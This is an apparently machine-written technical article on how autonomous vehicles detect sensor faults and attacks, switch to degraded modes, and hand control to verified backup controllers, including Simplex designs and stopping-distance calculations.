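# Fallback, Degraded Modes and Self-Recovery in Autonomous Vehicles: Redundancy, Diversity and Their Trade-offs

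## Faults, attacks and the kinds of response a driverless vehicle has

An autonomous vehicle senses its surroundings, plans a path and operates its own steering, brakes and motor without continuous input from a human driver. Its fallback is what it does when it can no longer safely operate as normal, for example because a sensor has failed, a program has crashed or someone is interfering with the system. The driver of an ordinary car deals with such problems, but a driverless car may have nobody to do so, and its engineers have to build the response into the vehicle. They mainly use spare equipment, programs that monitor other programs, reduced ways of driving and planned ways of stopping. Many of these methods come from fault-tolerant computing and aviation.

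A car is traveling on a highway at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) when its forward lidar stops working. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser light it sends out. The car also has forward-facing cameras and radar. It could respond in several ways, each of which depends on something the engineers had to provide beforehand.

A vehicle that loses its lidar could carry on as before. This is safe only if the remaining sensors cover everything the lidar covered, at the same range and in the same conditions, which is a hard requirement to meet. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, say that cameras, lidars and radars provide overlapping but not equivalent information. Cameras give the richest picture, but they perform poorly in glare and bad weather, and depth can only be estimated from the geometry of their images. Radar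 works far better in darkness and rain, but it can report ghost objects when its signal bounces off several surfaces, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*.

A car that has lost some of its sensors could slow down. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so a shorter sensing range may be enough. To do this, the car needs an estimate of how far its remaining sensors can detect.

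A vehicle that loses its lidar could switch to other sensors, provided that its software can work without lidar data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) presents an object detector that combines cameras and lidar. The researchers first trained the camera part to work alone. When they skipped that stage, the detector performed much worse without lidar. The system in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) estimates its own position and switches from lidar to radar when smoke spoils the lidar data. It treats lidar data as stale after 1.5 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 45 meters. A radar backup that can locate the car on the map may also still fail to detect a stopped truck.

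Pulling over requires working steering and brakes, sensing to the side and rear for the lane changes, and a free shoulder. It also takes time; *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which the search for a safe stopping place could take several minutes. Stopping in the lane requires the least, but it leaves a stationary car in fast traffic. The simplest emergency channel in Fu and colleagues' own design uses no sensors and only stops the vehicle.

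### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard distinction between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is wrong behavior at the output.

Suppose the laser in a car's lidar loses power, which is a fault. The sensor then picks up too few reflections, and the car's internal list of obstacles omits a stopped truck, which is an error. If the car then does not brake for the truck, that is a failure. The error may not lead to a failure, because the radar may still add the truck to the list. Most fallback techniques act after an error occurs and before it causes a failure.

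The labels also depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Missing lidar data is a failure of the lidar, which is meant to deliver that data, but a fault within the car as a whole. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and an error latent until it is detected. Dormant faults are a particular problem in backup equipment, which may go unused for months.

### Random faults, design faults and attacks

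Random hardware faults come from physical wear or disturbance, such as an aging laser, a worn bearing in the scanning unit, or a cosmic ray that corrupts a memory cell. They occur independently of the traffic around the car and mostly independently of the state of other components. An identical spare is therefore a good remedy, because two healthy lidars are unlikely to wear out in the same minute. This remedy relies on components failing independently, but a burst of electromagnetic radiation, for example, can upset several at once.

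A design fault, which safety engineers usually call a systematic fault, is a mistake in the specification, the hardware design or the software. Every copy of the product contains it. If a certain pattern of reflections crashes the lidar's software, the software in a second lidar of the same model, pointed at the same road, will probably crash too. A fault that the same input triggers every time therefore calls for a backup with a different design. Some software faults, however, appear only under a rare combination of internal states and timing, and for these Avižienis and colleagues consider it adequate to return to an earlier saved state and run the program again.

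An attack is a fault that somebody deliberately causes from outside, for instance by feeding false signals to a sensor. Attackers can adapt by waiting until the car is on a bend, watching how it responds and trying again, or targeting the backup as well as the main system. A failure rate averaged over many hours of driving therefore gives little guidance about what they will achieve. Attacks overlap with design faults, since an attacker usually needs a vulnerability to exploit, typically a software flaw. The fallback can also become a target. For example, if a car is designed to stop whenever it loses lidar data, an attacker can stop it by blocking that data.

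Fog does not fit neatly into any of these classes. A lidar in fog may be working perfectly and still return poor data. The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a working system is not good enough for the situation. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both kinds of problem, because both corrupt the sensor's output. Their testing toolkit has 94 routines that add simulated faults to camera, lidar and radar data, including faults caused by broken hardware, bad weather, miscalibration and software errors. For choosing backup sensors, fog is more like a design fault than a random one, because it affects every lidar on the car at once.

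### Redundancy and design diversity

Redundancy means having more than one means of doing the same job. A channel is a complete path from sensing to command that can do a task without the others. The Boeing 777's flight controls use three channels and a voter, so that two good channels can outvote a bad one. Fu and colleagues consider this too expensive for cars and propose a full main channel with simpler, cheaper ones beside it. How much redundancy a car needs depends on what it must still do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi point out that a car that has to continue its journey may need different hardware from one that only has to come to a controlled stop. Voting can also hide bad channels so well that the spares fail one after another unnoticed, so practical designs detect and report the faults they outvote.

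Design diversity means building redundant channels differently to reduce the risk of common-mode failure, in which a shared cause, such as a mistake or an attack, defeats several channels at once. A car may combine lidar with radar, or pair a learned perception program with a simpler one that follows fixed rules. Diversity costs more to develop and test, and its benefit is hard to measure. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, note that because of this difficulty in measurement, US aviation guidance discourages relying on separately written versions of the same software as the primary route to reliability. They also ask what a car should do when two different channels disagree but both appear healthy, since comparing their outputs reveals the conflict but not which channel is wrong.

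### Fail-safe, fail-silent, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers classify systems by how they behave after a fault. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the published definitions of these classes and found overlaps and contradictions among them.

A fail-safe system gives up its normal function and moves to a defined safe condition. Stolte and colleagues' example is Safe Halt, an emergency stopping system from a German research project. During normal driving, the car's main software keeps supplying an emergency path with speed limits. If the main software fails, Safe Halt steers the car along that path to a stop and uses a separate obstacle detector to avoid collisions.

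A fail-silent system produces no output once it has failed. Fu and colleagues describe an electronic braking design with two fail-silent channels. A failed channel can't spread its errors, and the fallback channel takes over. Fail-silent components are useful as long as something else can do their job.

A fail-degraded system keeps working at below-normal performance, in a state called a degraded mode. For example, a combustion engine in limp-home mode lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

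A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a failure, at least long enough to reach safety. Electronic steering with two motors is fail-operational if, when one motor fails and stops exerting force, the other can supply all the steering force the car requires. Stolte and colleagues reserve the term for cases like this, in which performance stays at its normal level, and would call the steering fail-degraded if the second motor were too weak to supply all the force. Most of the definitions they reviewed are looser and require only that the system keep working until it reaches a defined safe condition. The looser meaning is more practical for a driverless car, because steering and braking need to work only until the car has stopped somewhere acceptable.

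Under any definition, a system is fail-operational only with respect to a particular set of faults. Steering that still works after one motor fails may not work after both fail, so describing a car as "fail-operational" is incomplete without naming the faults.

### Why switching off is not enough

A moving car cannot safely respond to a fault by just cutting the power, as an electric heater can. From 30 meters per second, braking at a moderate 4 meters per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 meters, and something has to steer throughout. Where the car stops also matters. Törngren and colleagues give the left lane of a highway and a tunnel as places where simply stopping could be highly undesirable and risky. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a fail-safe response to bring the vehicle to a stop within a finite time and to meet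 its safety constraints all the way there. Even then, the maneuver can cause a collision if other road users do not behave as the designers assumed.

An aircraft cannot pull over and must stay controllable until it lands. Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, concludes that cars, unlike aircraft, need to tolerate only single faults, because a car can usually reach a safe state more easily and quickly. This argument is sound for a stop that takes seconds, but weaker if the search for a stopping place lasts minutes, because a second fault has more time to occur. Fu and colleagues designed their system to handle two simultaneous faults and some combinations of three.

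A fallback aims for a stable stopped state called the minimal risk condition, and the driving that leads to it is the minimal risk maneuver. The first global rules for fully autonomous driving, adopted in June 2026 according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. Draft guidance on those rules, as summarized by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, gives possible endings that plainly differ in safety: a stop in the lane, a stop on the shoulder, an exit from the highway and the nearest parking spot.

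### Who performs the fallback

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 3 and 4, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. If a level 3 system can no longer drive, a person in the car must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even if the people on board are asleep.

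SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. The boundary between the levels is a little blurred in practice, because some level 3 systems can stop by themselves when there is a clear shoulder beside them but need a person when there is none. The 2021 edition kept and clarified this possibility, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International.

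Each system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its designers built it for and, where the law requires approval, a regulator has approved. These may include types of road, speeds, weather and light. A vehicle needs a fallback when it leaves this domain, just as it does when a part breaks. If a car may drive only in dry weather and heavy snow begins, it has to stop driving normally even if every component is working. Losing the lidar can have a similar effect, because a car that could handle an unlit road with lidar may not be able to with cameras and radar alone.

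### From detection to recovery

A full response to a fault has five steps: detect it, locate it, switch to something else, operate in a degraded mode, and then either stop or recover. For the lost lidar, detection means recognizing that the data is missing or wrong. Location means working out whether the fault is in the lidar itself, its cable or the software that reads it. The car then switches to the cameras and radar, drives more slowly, and finally pulls over or, if the lidar works again and has proved reliable, resumes normal driving.

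*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) shows the first three steps inside a perception system. One monitor checks several perception models for consistency, and the system excludes any model with inconsistent output from the combined result. Another monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the system switches to a simpler perception path that uses no AI.

The order can vary. A car may well brake before it has located the fault, and a voting system can suppress a bad output without a separate detection step. The last step also depends on the kind of fault. A brief disturbance may need no repair, but a recurring error points to a lasting defect, and a car that restores a defective sensor too readily will soon have to switch away from it again.

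Coverage is the probability that a system will detect, locate and switch around a failure once it happens. Avižienis and colleagues stress that incomplete coverage severely limits what spare equipment can add, because a backup is useless if the system doesn't switch to it. If the system misses a fault, the car keeps driving on false information. A false alarm takes a healthy lidar out of service and, in a car with a cautious fallback, may cause an unnecessary stop in a live lane.

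## Detecting that a sensor or channel can no longer be trusted

A lidar failure is easy to notice when the data stops, but harder to catch when the lidar keeps sending wrong data, because each measurement may look normal. Engineers therefore use several kinds of check, each of which misses faults that another can find.

### Self-tests and heartbeats

In a self-test, a component checks its own condition. A lidar can measure its laser power and the speed of its spinning mirror, and a computer can write a pattern to memory and read it back. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), on emergency braking systems, defines a self-check as a built-in function that looks for failures semi-continuously. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping on highways, lets the driver switch the system on only if the self-check is positive and no failure affects safe operation.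 If either condition stops holding, the system must normally ask the driver at once to take over.

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at fixed intervals. If no message arrives before a deadline, the receiver treats the sender as failed. For a lidar that delivers ten scans a second, a deadline of 0.15 seconds triggers an alarm after one late scan. A deadline of 0.5 seconds allows a few missing scans, but a car at 30 meters per second covers 15 meters in that time.

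A heartbeat shows only that the sender is running and can communicate. A frozen camera program may keep sending the same picture, so the receiver should also check when the sensor recorded the data. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) delayed the lidar data going into a detector that combines lidar and cameras. With a one-second delay, the detector missed a vehicle 10 meters ahead.

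None of these checks catches false data that arrives on time from working equipment. A satellite receiver processing false signals can pass all its self-tests, and so can a working lidar in fog.

### Comparing sensors with each other

Suppose a car's satellite receiver places it 0.5 meters to the left of the position that its lidar gives by matching the surroundings to a stored map. At least one of them is wrong, but a satellite error of 0.5 meters to the left and a lidar error of 0.5 meters to the right would produce the same disagreement. Averaging the two positions doesn't solve the problem, because if one sensor is right, the average is wrong by 0.25 meters.

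When the satellite receiver and the lidar give different positions, a third source can help identify which is wrong. If the car also works out its position from the lane markings in its camera images, and this agrees with the lidar to within a few centimeters, the receiver is probably wrong. The car can then ignore the receiver and use the lidar and camera to recover. This reasoning assumes that only one source is wrong. If the lidar and camera positions both rely on the same outdated map, they may agree on a false position and cause the car to reject a correct reading from the receiver.

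The third source can measure motion instead of position. Wheel-speed sensors and a gyroscope, which measures rotation, track how the car has moved over the last few seconds. If the satellite position jumps two meters sideways in a tenth of a second and the gyroscope registers no turn, the satellite receiver is almost certainly wrong.

Comparing detected objects is a less reliable way to find faults, because a camera may detect a pedestrian whose radar reflection is too weak to register, even when both sensors are working normally. The comparison must therefore account for what each sensor should be able to detect at that distance and in that weather. Otherwise, the car would treat ordinary differences between sensors as faults.

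### Comparing a sensor with a motion model

A car can predict its next position from its last estimated position, its speed and its steering. The residual is the measurement minus the prediction:

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

Here y(k) is the value the sensor reports at measurement k, and ŷ(k) is the value the model predicts. If the model predicts that the car is 0.1 meters left of the lane's center and the sensor reports 0.6 meters left, the residual is 0.5 meters.

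*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) uses a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, to predict each sensor measurement. After each measurement, the filter corrects its estimate by some fraction of the residual, which is the difference between the measured and predicted values. When nothing is wrong, the residual averages zero and has a known spread. A lasting change in either suggests a fault or an attack, but it could also mean that the model is wrong, for example because the car is sliding on ice and not going where its wheels point.

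The filter's corrections can hide slow errors. Suppose false position data drifts sideways by 0.01 meters per measurement, and the filter moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new measurement. The estimate then follows the false data, and the residual levels off at 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 meters. An alarm set at 0.5 meters would never go off, however far the car strayed. To catch this drift, the car needs a prediction that does not depend on the suspect sensor, such as one based on wheel speed and the gyroscope. That prediction is accurate only for a limited time because its small errors add up.

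### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. It catches sudden jumps quickly, but it ignores all earlier measurements, so a small error that persists for many measurements may never set it off. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, adds up the evidence over time. The version in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) uses the size of the residual, ignoring its sign:

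S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

The sum S starts at zero. For each measurement, the test adds the size of the residual to S and subtracts a fixed allowance b for normal noise, but never lets S fall below zero. When S exceeds a threshold, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

The allowance, b, must exceed the average size of the residual in normal driving. Otherwise S climbs steadily in a healthy car and eventually causes a false alarm, however high the threshold. Murguia and Ruths similarly prove that b must exceed the number of quantities measured at each step in their version of the test, which squares the residuals and scales them by their expected noise. But if b is too large, it cancels out small, persistent errors that the test should catch.

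Once b is fixed, raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer, but S then takes longer to reach it after a real fault. Murguia and Ruths calculate the threshold from the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. This rate is one divided by the average number of measurements before a false alarm.

### A slow drift within a lane

Suppose false position data drifts sideways at 0.1 meters per second and the prediction comes from unaffected sensors. The residual crosses a simple 0.5-meter threshold after 5 seconds. At 30 meters per second, the car has traveled 150 meters by then, and if it has been steering by the false data, it is half a meter from where it should be.

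*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts et al., 2019) calculates how much sideways position error a car can tolerate before it may leave its lane. The limit is 0.85 meters for a mid-size car in a 3.6-meter freeway lane. If the error grows by 0.1 meters per second and the alarm comes after 5 seconds, 0.35 meters remain, and the car has 3.5 seconds to switch to another position source. On a local road, the same car's limit is only 0.48 meters, so it could reach the edge of its lane after 4.8 seconds, before the alarm. The limits shrink further once errors in the estimated heading are included. For the widest passenger vehicles, the paper allows a position error of 0.57 meters on freeways and 0.29 meters on local streets.

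A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but causes more false alarms. Reid and colleagues require a vehicle's sideways position on a freeway to be accurate to within 0.20 meters 95% of the time, which corresponds to random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.10 meters. The table assumes this noise level, ten measurements a second and independent errors. Its alarm times are calculated from the drift alone.

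| Test | Alarm after | Sideways error at alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single residual above 0.5 m | 5 s | 0.50 m | about 2 days |
| Single residual above 0.4 m | 4 s | 0.40 m | about 26 minutes |
| Single residual above 0.3 m | 3 s | 0.30 m | about 37 seconds |
| Cumulative sum, b = 0.1 m, threshold 1.3 m | 2.6 s | 0.26 m | about 2 days |

Lowering the simple threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 meters detects the fault two seconds sooner, but causes a false alarm roughly every 37 seconds, too often for any fallback to act on sensibly. The cumulative sum does better. It stays at zero for the first second, while the residual is no larger than b, then reaches 0.55 meters after two seconds and passes 1.3 meters after 2.6 seconds. Its false alarms are about as rare as those of the 0.5-meter threshold.

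The advantage is somewhat smaller in practice because noise will usually push one measurement over the 0.5-meter threshold after about four seconds, while the cumulative sum still takes about 2.5 seconds. Real position errors are also correlated over time. Reflections from a tall building can shift a satellite-based position estimate for many seconds, which the cumulative-sum test cannot distinguish from the start of a fault.

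*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) states that, when the statistics before and after a change are known, the detection delay of the best tests grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five measurements to the delay if a fault shifts the measurements by one standard deviation of the noise, and about 460 if the shift is a tenth as large. In the paper's example of such a small shift, a cumulative-sum test with a threshold of 2 detected the change after 60 measurements. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm long before the change.

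An attacker who knows the test can try to keep the false data just below the test's threshold. Murguia and Ruths calculated how much error this could cause without raising an alarm, assuming the attacker knows the system completely and controls every sensor. The hidden error has an upper limit if the system naturally returns to equilibrium, but it can grow indefinitely if the system is unstable. A car's sideways position does not return to the lane's center by itself, so small undetected errors in each measurement can add up to a large one.

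The acceptable delay also depends on where the car is. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) argues that a car in an outermost lane can sometimes tolerate more error toward the road's edge than toward neighboring traffic. A car could adjust its alarm thresholds accordingly, but it would need reliable information about what lies beyond the lane line.

### Inputs unlike the training data

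A motion model can predict where the car will be but not what a camera image should contain, so learned perception programs need a different kind of check. An out-of-distribution monitor estimates how much an input differs from the program's training data. One common method uses the program's internal features, which are lists of numbers that summarize each image. The monitor raises an alarm if the new image's features are too far from those of the training images. Other methods use the program's confidence scores, or train a second network to reconstruct normal images and check how badly it reconstructs the new one.

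These monitors can detect a dirty lens, unusual weather or an object absent from the training data. They don't need a second sensor or a list of possible faults. *Connected Dependability Cage*, discussed above, uses a monitor of this type.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise an alarm even when the detector is right, for example when it correctly recognizes a truck with an unusual paint job. More dangerously, the monitor can fail to raise an alarm when the detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene that closely resembles its training data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this second problem by trying to detect when an object detector has missed a safety-critical object.

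False alarms are a serious problem here too. Researchers often compare out-of-distribution monitors at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. At ten images a second, a monitor with that threshold would flag a normal image every two seconds on average. A car therefore has to combine results over time, for instance with a cumulative sum, which delays detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) considers runtime monitors for aircraft that land using cameras, where the aircraft descends as well as moves forward during any delay.

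### How sensor errors reach the steering and brakes

A wrong measurement matters only if it changes what the vehicle does. Zhang and colleagues studied 121 papers on sensor attacks and defenses for cars, ground robots and drones, and drew graphs of how the resulting errors spread. The nodes represent the attack, the errors it causes inside the vehicle and physical results such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for one error to cause the next. The nodes also describe properties of the errors, such as how precisely an attacker controls them, how many consecutive measurements they affect and how close to the car they appear.

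One of the graphs starts with false lidar data that looks like a vehicle. If this phantom vehicle appears right in front of the car, the planner brakes hard, but a convincing phantom is difficult to create at close range because a real object there would return a dense cloud of points. A phantom farther away is easier to create. If it persists and seems to move, the tracking program follows it, the prediction program may forecast that it will cross the car's path, and the planner brakes.

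The graphs are qualitative and give no probabilities. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen outside researchers who reviewed a sample mostly considered the graphs accurate, though only 53% approved of how they represent uncertainty. The study covers vehicles with separate programs for perception, planning and control, so its conclusions may not apply to cars in which one network handles all three.

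Most of the eight findings that Zhang and colleagues draw from this work describe obstacles for the attacker. The first is that false data from one sensor often has no effect when the car combines data from several. If an object disappears from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. However, researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization against combined sensors. This makes many published attacks less convincing, but it also leaves little direct evidence that combining sensors would stop them.

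The next three findings concern how well an attacker can control the error. Weather, lighting and incomplete knowledge of the car make an attack less precise. Many attacks also have to last, because tracking programs and Kalman filters smooth out brief errors. In one earlier experiment, keeping up a false prediction for six consecutive frames was much harder than causing it once. Finally, an error generally has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking or a collision, and close objects are the hardest to fake or hide. An imprecise attack can still be harmful. Zhang and colleagues say that false satellite signals can often control the car's estimated position only to within meters, but an error of one meter is already more than the room a mid-size car has within a freeway lane. The car then has to rely on its other position sources to limit the damage.

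An attack that works in a laboratory may fail on a car for two more reasons. First, researchers often test attacks on a simple chain of perception programs, whereas real driving software has extra safeguards. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, uses a vulnerable prediction network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and it may make no prediction for a parked car. Second, other errors, such as a misread traffic sign or a delayed detection, cause harm only in particular traffic situations.

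The last two findings favor the attacker. Tracking and prediction can turn a small detection error into a large planning error, and an error in the autonomous vehicle's own position can spread to object detection, prediction and planning, which all use that position. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated both effects on recorded driving data. In one test, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, and the tracking program discarded the car's history and the prediction program stopped forecasting its movement. In another, an error of less than a meter in the autonomous vehicle's own position led to a false prediction that another vehicle would accelerate toward it.

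Checking for consistency over time could catch the change of label from car to motorcycle, since an object's type should stay the same. A check on the size of position errors would miss it because the object's position did not change. Zhang and colleagues consider consistency checks most effective outdoors, where the surroundings offer many details to compare.

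## Handing control to a simpler backup controller

A fault alarm is useful only if something else can then drive the car. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and adds a rule for switching between them. It is a form of runtime assurance, which monitors a complex controller during operation and overrides it when it threatens safety.

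Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute originally developed Simplex to let engineers change control software safely while it was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). Lui Sha, one of its developers, turned it into a general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity." Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

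Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast new program sorts a list, and a simple check tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the new program does. A car can't test its steering commands this way because it can't take back a wrong one. Its monitor has to check whether the backup could still rescue the car after the next command.

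### The controllers and the monitor

The high-performance controller drives in normal conditions. It may be a neural network or an entire learned driving program, and nobody has proved that it is safe. The safety controller can do less, perhaps only brake in its lane, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove how it will behave. The monitor tracks the vehicle's state and selects which controller's commands reach the steering, brakes and motor. The monitor and the safety controller must both be correct, because nothing else in the design checks them.

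Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the use of a backup controller as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can do more than the backup, but its commands take effect only while the monitor's conditions hold. They also distinguish switching, which gives the backup full control, from shielding, which blocks or alters individual commands but leaves the learned controller in charge. Doer/checker/fallback designs for cars divide the work similarly.

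### The recoverable region

The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the safety controller can still keep the vehicle safe. A state is a list of numbers such as the vehicle's position, speed and heading. Every state in the region must be safe, and a safety controller that takes over inside the region must be able to keep the vehicle there. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) calls a region with this second property an invariant set and requires the vehicle to be in it when control switches.

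Engineers usually can't calculate the exact region, so they look for a simpler shape that fits inside it. The usual choice is

xᵀPx ≤ 1

Here x is a column of numbers describing how far the vehicle is from its target state, xᵀ is the same numbers written as a row, and P is a table of constants (a symmetric, positive-definite matrix). If x has two numbers, the region is an ellipse. Engineers choose P so that xᵀPx keeps falling while the safety controller is driving, so the vehicle can't leave the region.

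For example, consider a car with one meter of room on each side of its lane. It is e meters to the left of the center and moving left at v meters per second. The backup steers so that the car's sideways acceleration is −(e + 2v) meters per second squared. One suitable region is

2e² + 2ev + v² ≤ 1

The largest value of e in this region is exactly 1 meter, so a car inside it stays in its lane. If the car is 0.5 meters left of center and drifting left at 0.4 meters per second, the formula gives 1.06, which puts the car just outside the region. If it is drifting back toward the center at the same speed, the formula gives 0.26. A rule that used only the distance from the center would treat these two situations alike.

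A car just outside the ellipse may still be recoverable, but the calculation no longer guarantees it, so the monitor sometimes takes control away unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the certified region limits how freely the high-performance controller can act, and they enlarge that region by choosing among several backup controllers.

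Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it must switch to the backup before the vehicle reaches the boundary. Suppose the car is 0.6 meters left of center and drifting left at 0.1 meters per second, which gives a value of 0.85. If a faulty command accelerates it to the left at 3 meters per second squared, the value reaches 1.44 a tenth of a second later. A monitor that waited for the value to pass 1 would act too late, so the monitor should predict the state at the next check and switch if the prediction falls outside the region.

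### The stopping-distance condition

When the backup can only brake, the recoverable region depends on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The car needs a distance of

d = vT + v²/(2a)

to stop, where v is its speed, T is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 meters per second squared, the car travels 10 meters before the brakes act and 50 meters while braking. The handover must therefore come while the obstacle is still more than 60 meters away. At 30 meters per second, the distance is 127.5 meters, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

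The 60 meters leaves no margin. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car may travel another 2 meters past the limit before the monitor detects it. The failing controller may also accelerate the car during the half-second delay. If it does so at 2 meters per second squared, the car needs about 65 meters to stop.

### Handing control back

Once the backup has stabilized the vehicle, the monitor can return control to the high-performance controller. If it does this as soon as the vehicle is back inside the boundary, the high-performance controller may push the vehicle straight out again, and control will switch rapidly back and forth. Alternating between two controllers can be unstable even if each is stable alone. Shielding can have a similar problem. Jäger and colleagues note that filters that continually correct commands can introduce chattering.

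The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the system switches to the backup when xᵀPx reaches 1 and switches back only when xᵀPx falls below 0.1. In the braking example, the backup could take over at 60 meters and return control only when the gap exceeds 80 meters.

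If the original controller is still faulty, hysteresis only slows the cycle of switching between controllers. Limiting the number of handovers, or requiring a person to confirm the return to the original controller, would stop it.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex prototypes in which a neural network and the safety software share a chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer among several operating systems, isolates the two. This is meant to prevent a crash or intrusion on the neural network's side from spreading to the safety controller.

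The first prototype balances a rod upright on a motor-driven arm. A network with 769 adjustable parameters controls the arm, and a simple linear controller is the backup. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks the state of the rod and whether the network's latest command has arrived on time. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network's commands drove it toward instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which brought the rod back near upright, and the network then resumed control.

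The researchers tested the edge of the recoverable region in simulation, varying the model's constants by 5%, and found no point from which the backup failed. They acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee this. They also left out the one-step prediction described above, because computing time was limited and the region was already conservative. They report that the rod never escaped in extensive experiments, but this part of the design relies on a safety margin rather than proof.

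The second prototype is a small rover that drove a 20-meter course through corridors, using lidar distances for steering. The safety controller limited the rover's speed to 1.5 meters per second near an obstacle and to 1 meter per second when the rover was closer. In the closest zone, the controller stopped the rover, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety controller ordered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover weaved and came too close to the walls, but the speed limits took effect and it finished the course without a safety stop.

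The researchers set the rover's zones by experiment, so the rover example has less formal support than the pendulum example, although its task is much closer to driving. They made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two meters wide.

### Checking a learned detector with a classical one

These designs assume that the monitor has accurate information about the vehicle and its surroundings. If a learned detector misses a stopped truck, a monitor that relies on it will treat the road as clear. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by checking the learned detector against a classical one. It cites four investigations of fatal crashes in which an automated system failed to detect something in its path or ignored it.

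The classical detector finds obstacles by working up each vertical column of lidar points and calculating the slope from one point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, so the detector assigns a point to an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. It doesn't identify objects, because avoiding a collision requires only the distance to an obstacle and the stretch of road it blocks.

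This simplicity allowed the researchers to calculate what the detector can always find. An obstacle at distance d is certain to register if its height h satisfies

h ≥ kd + c

where k and c depend on the lidar's beam angles, its mounting height and the detector's settings. A low obstacle may go undetected at long range because it can fall between two laser beams.

The safety layer compares the two detectors' results. If the classical detector finds an obstacle that the learned one has missed, and the car could hit it in the time it needs to stop, the safety layer brakes. For this to prevent a collision, the car must be slow enough to stop within the detector's proven range. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the limit:

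v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the deceleration, L is the longest computing delay and D is the proven range minus a safety margin. The same formula can set a speed limit after a car loses a sensor.

For their simulated car, the researchers assumed a deceleration of 7.5 meters per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 meters high, the back of a sedan. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 meters per second (64 km/h). At that speed the car needs about 21 meters to stop, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 meters. With the gentler braking and longer delay of the earlier example, the limit would be about 11 meters per second (40 km/h).

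The assumed delay was too short, because a guarantee has to use the worst case. In the researchers' own timing tests, the classical detector took up to 38 milliseconds and the comparison up to 10 more. A delay of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 meters per second.

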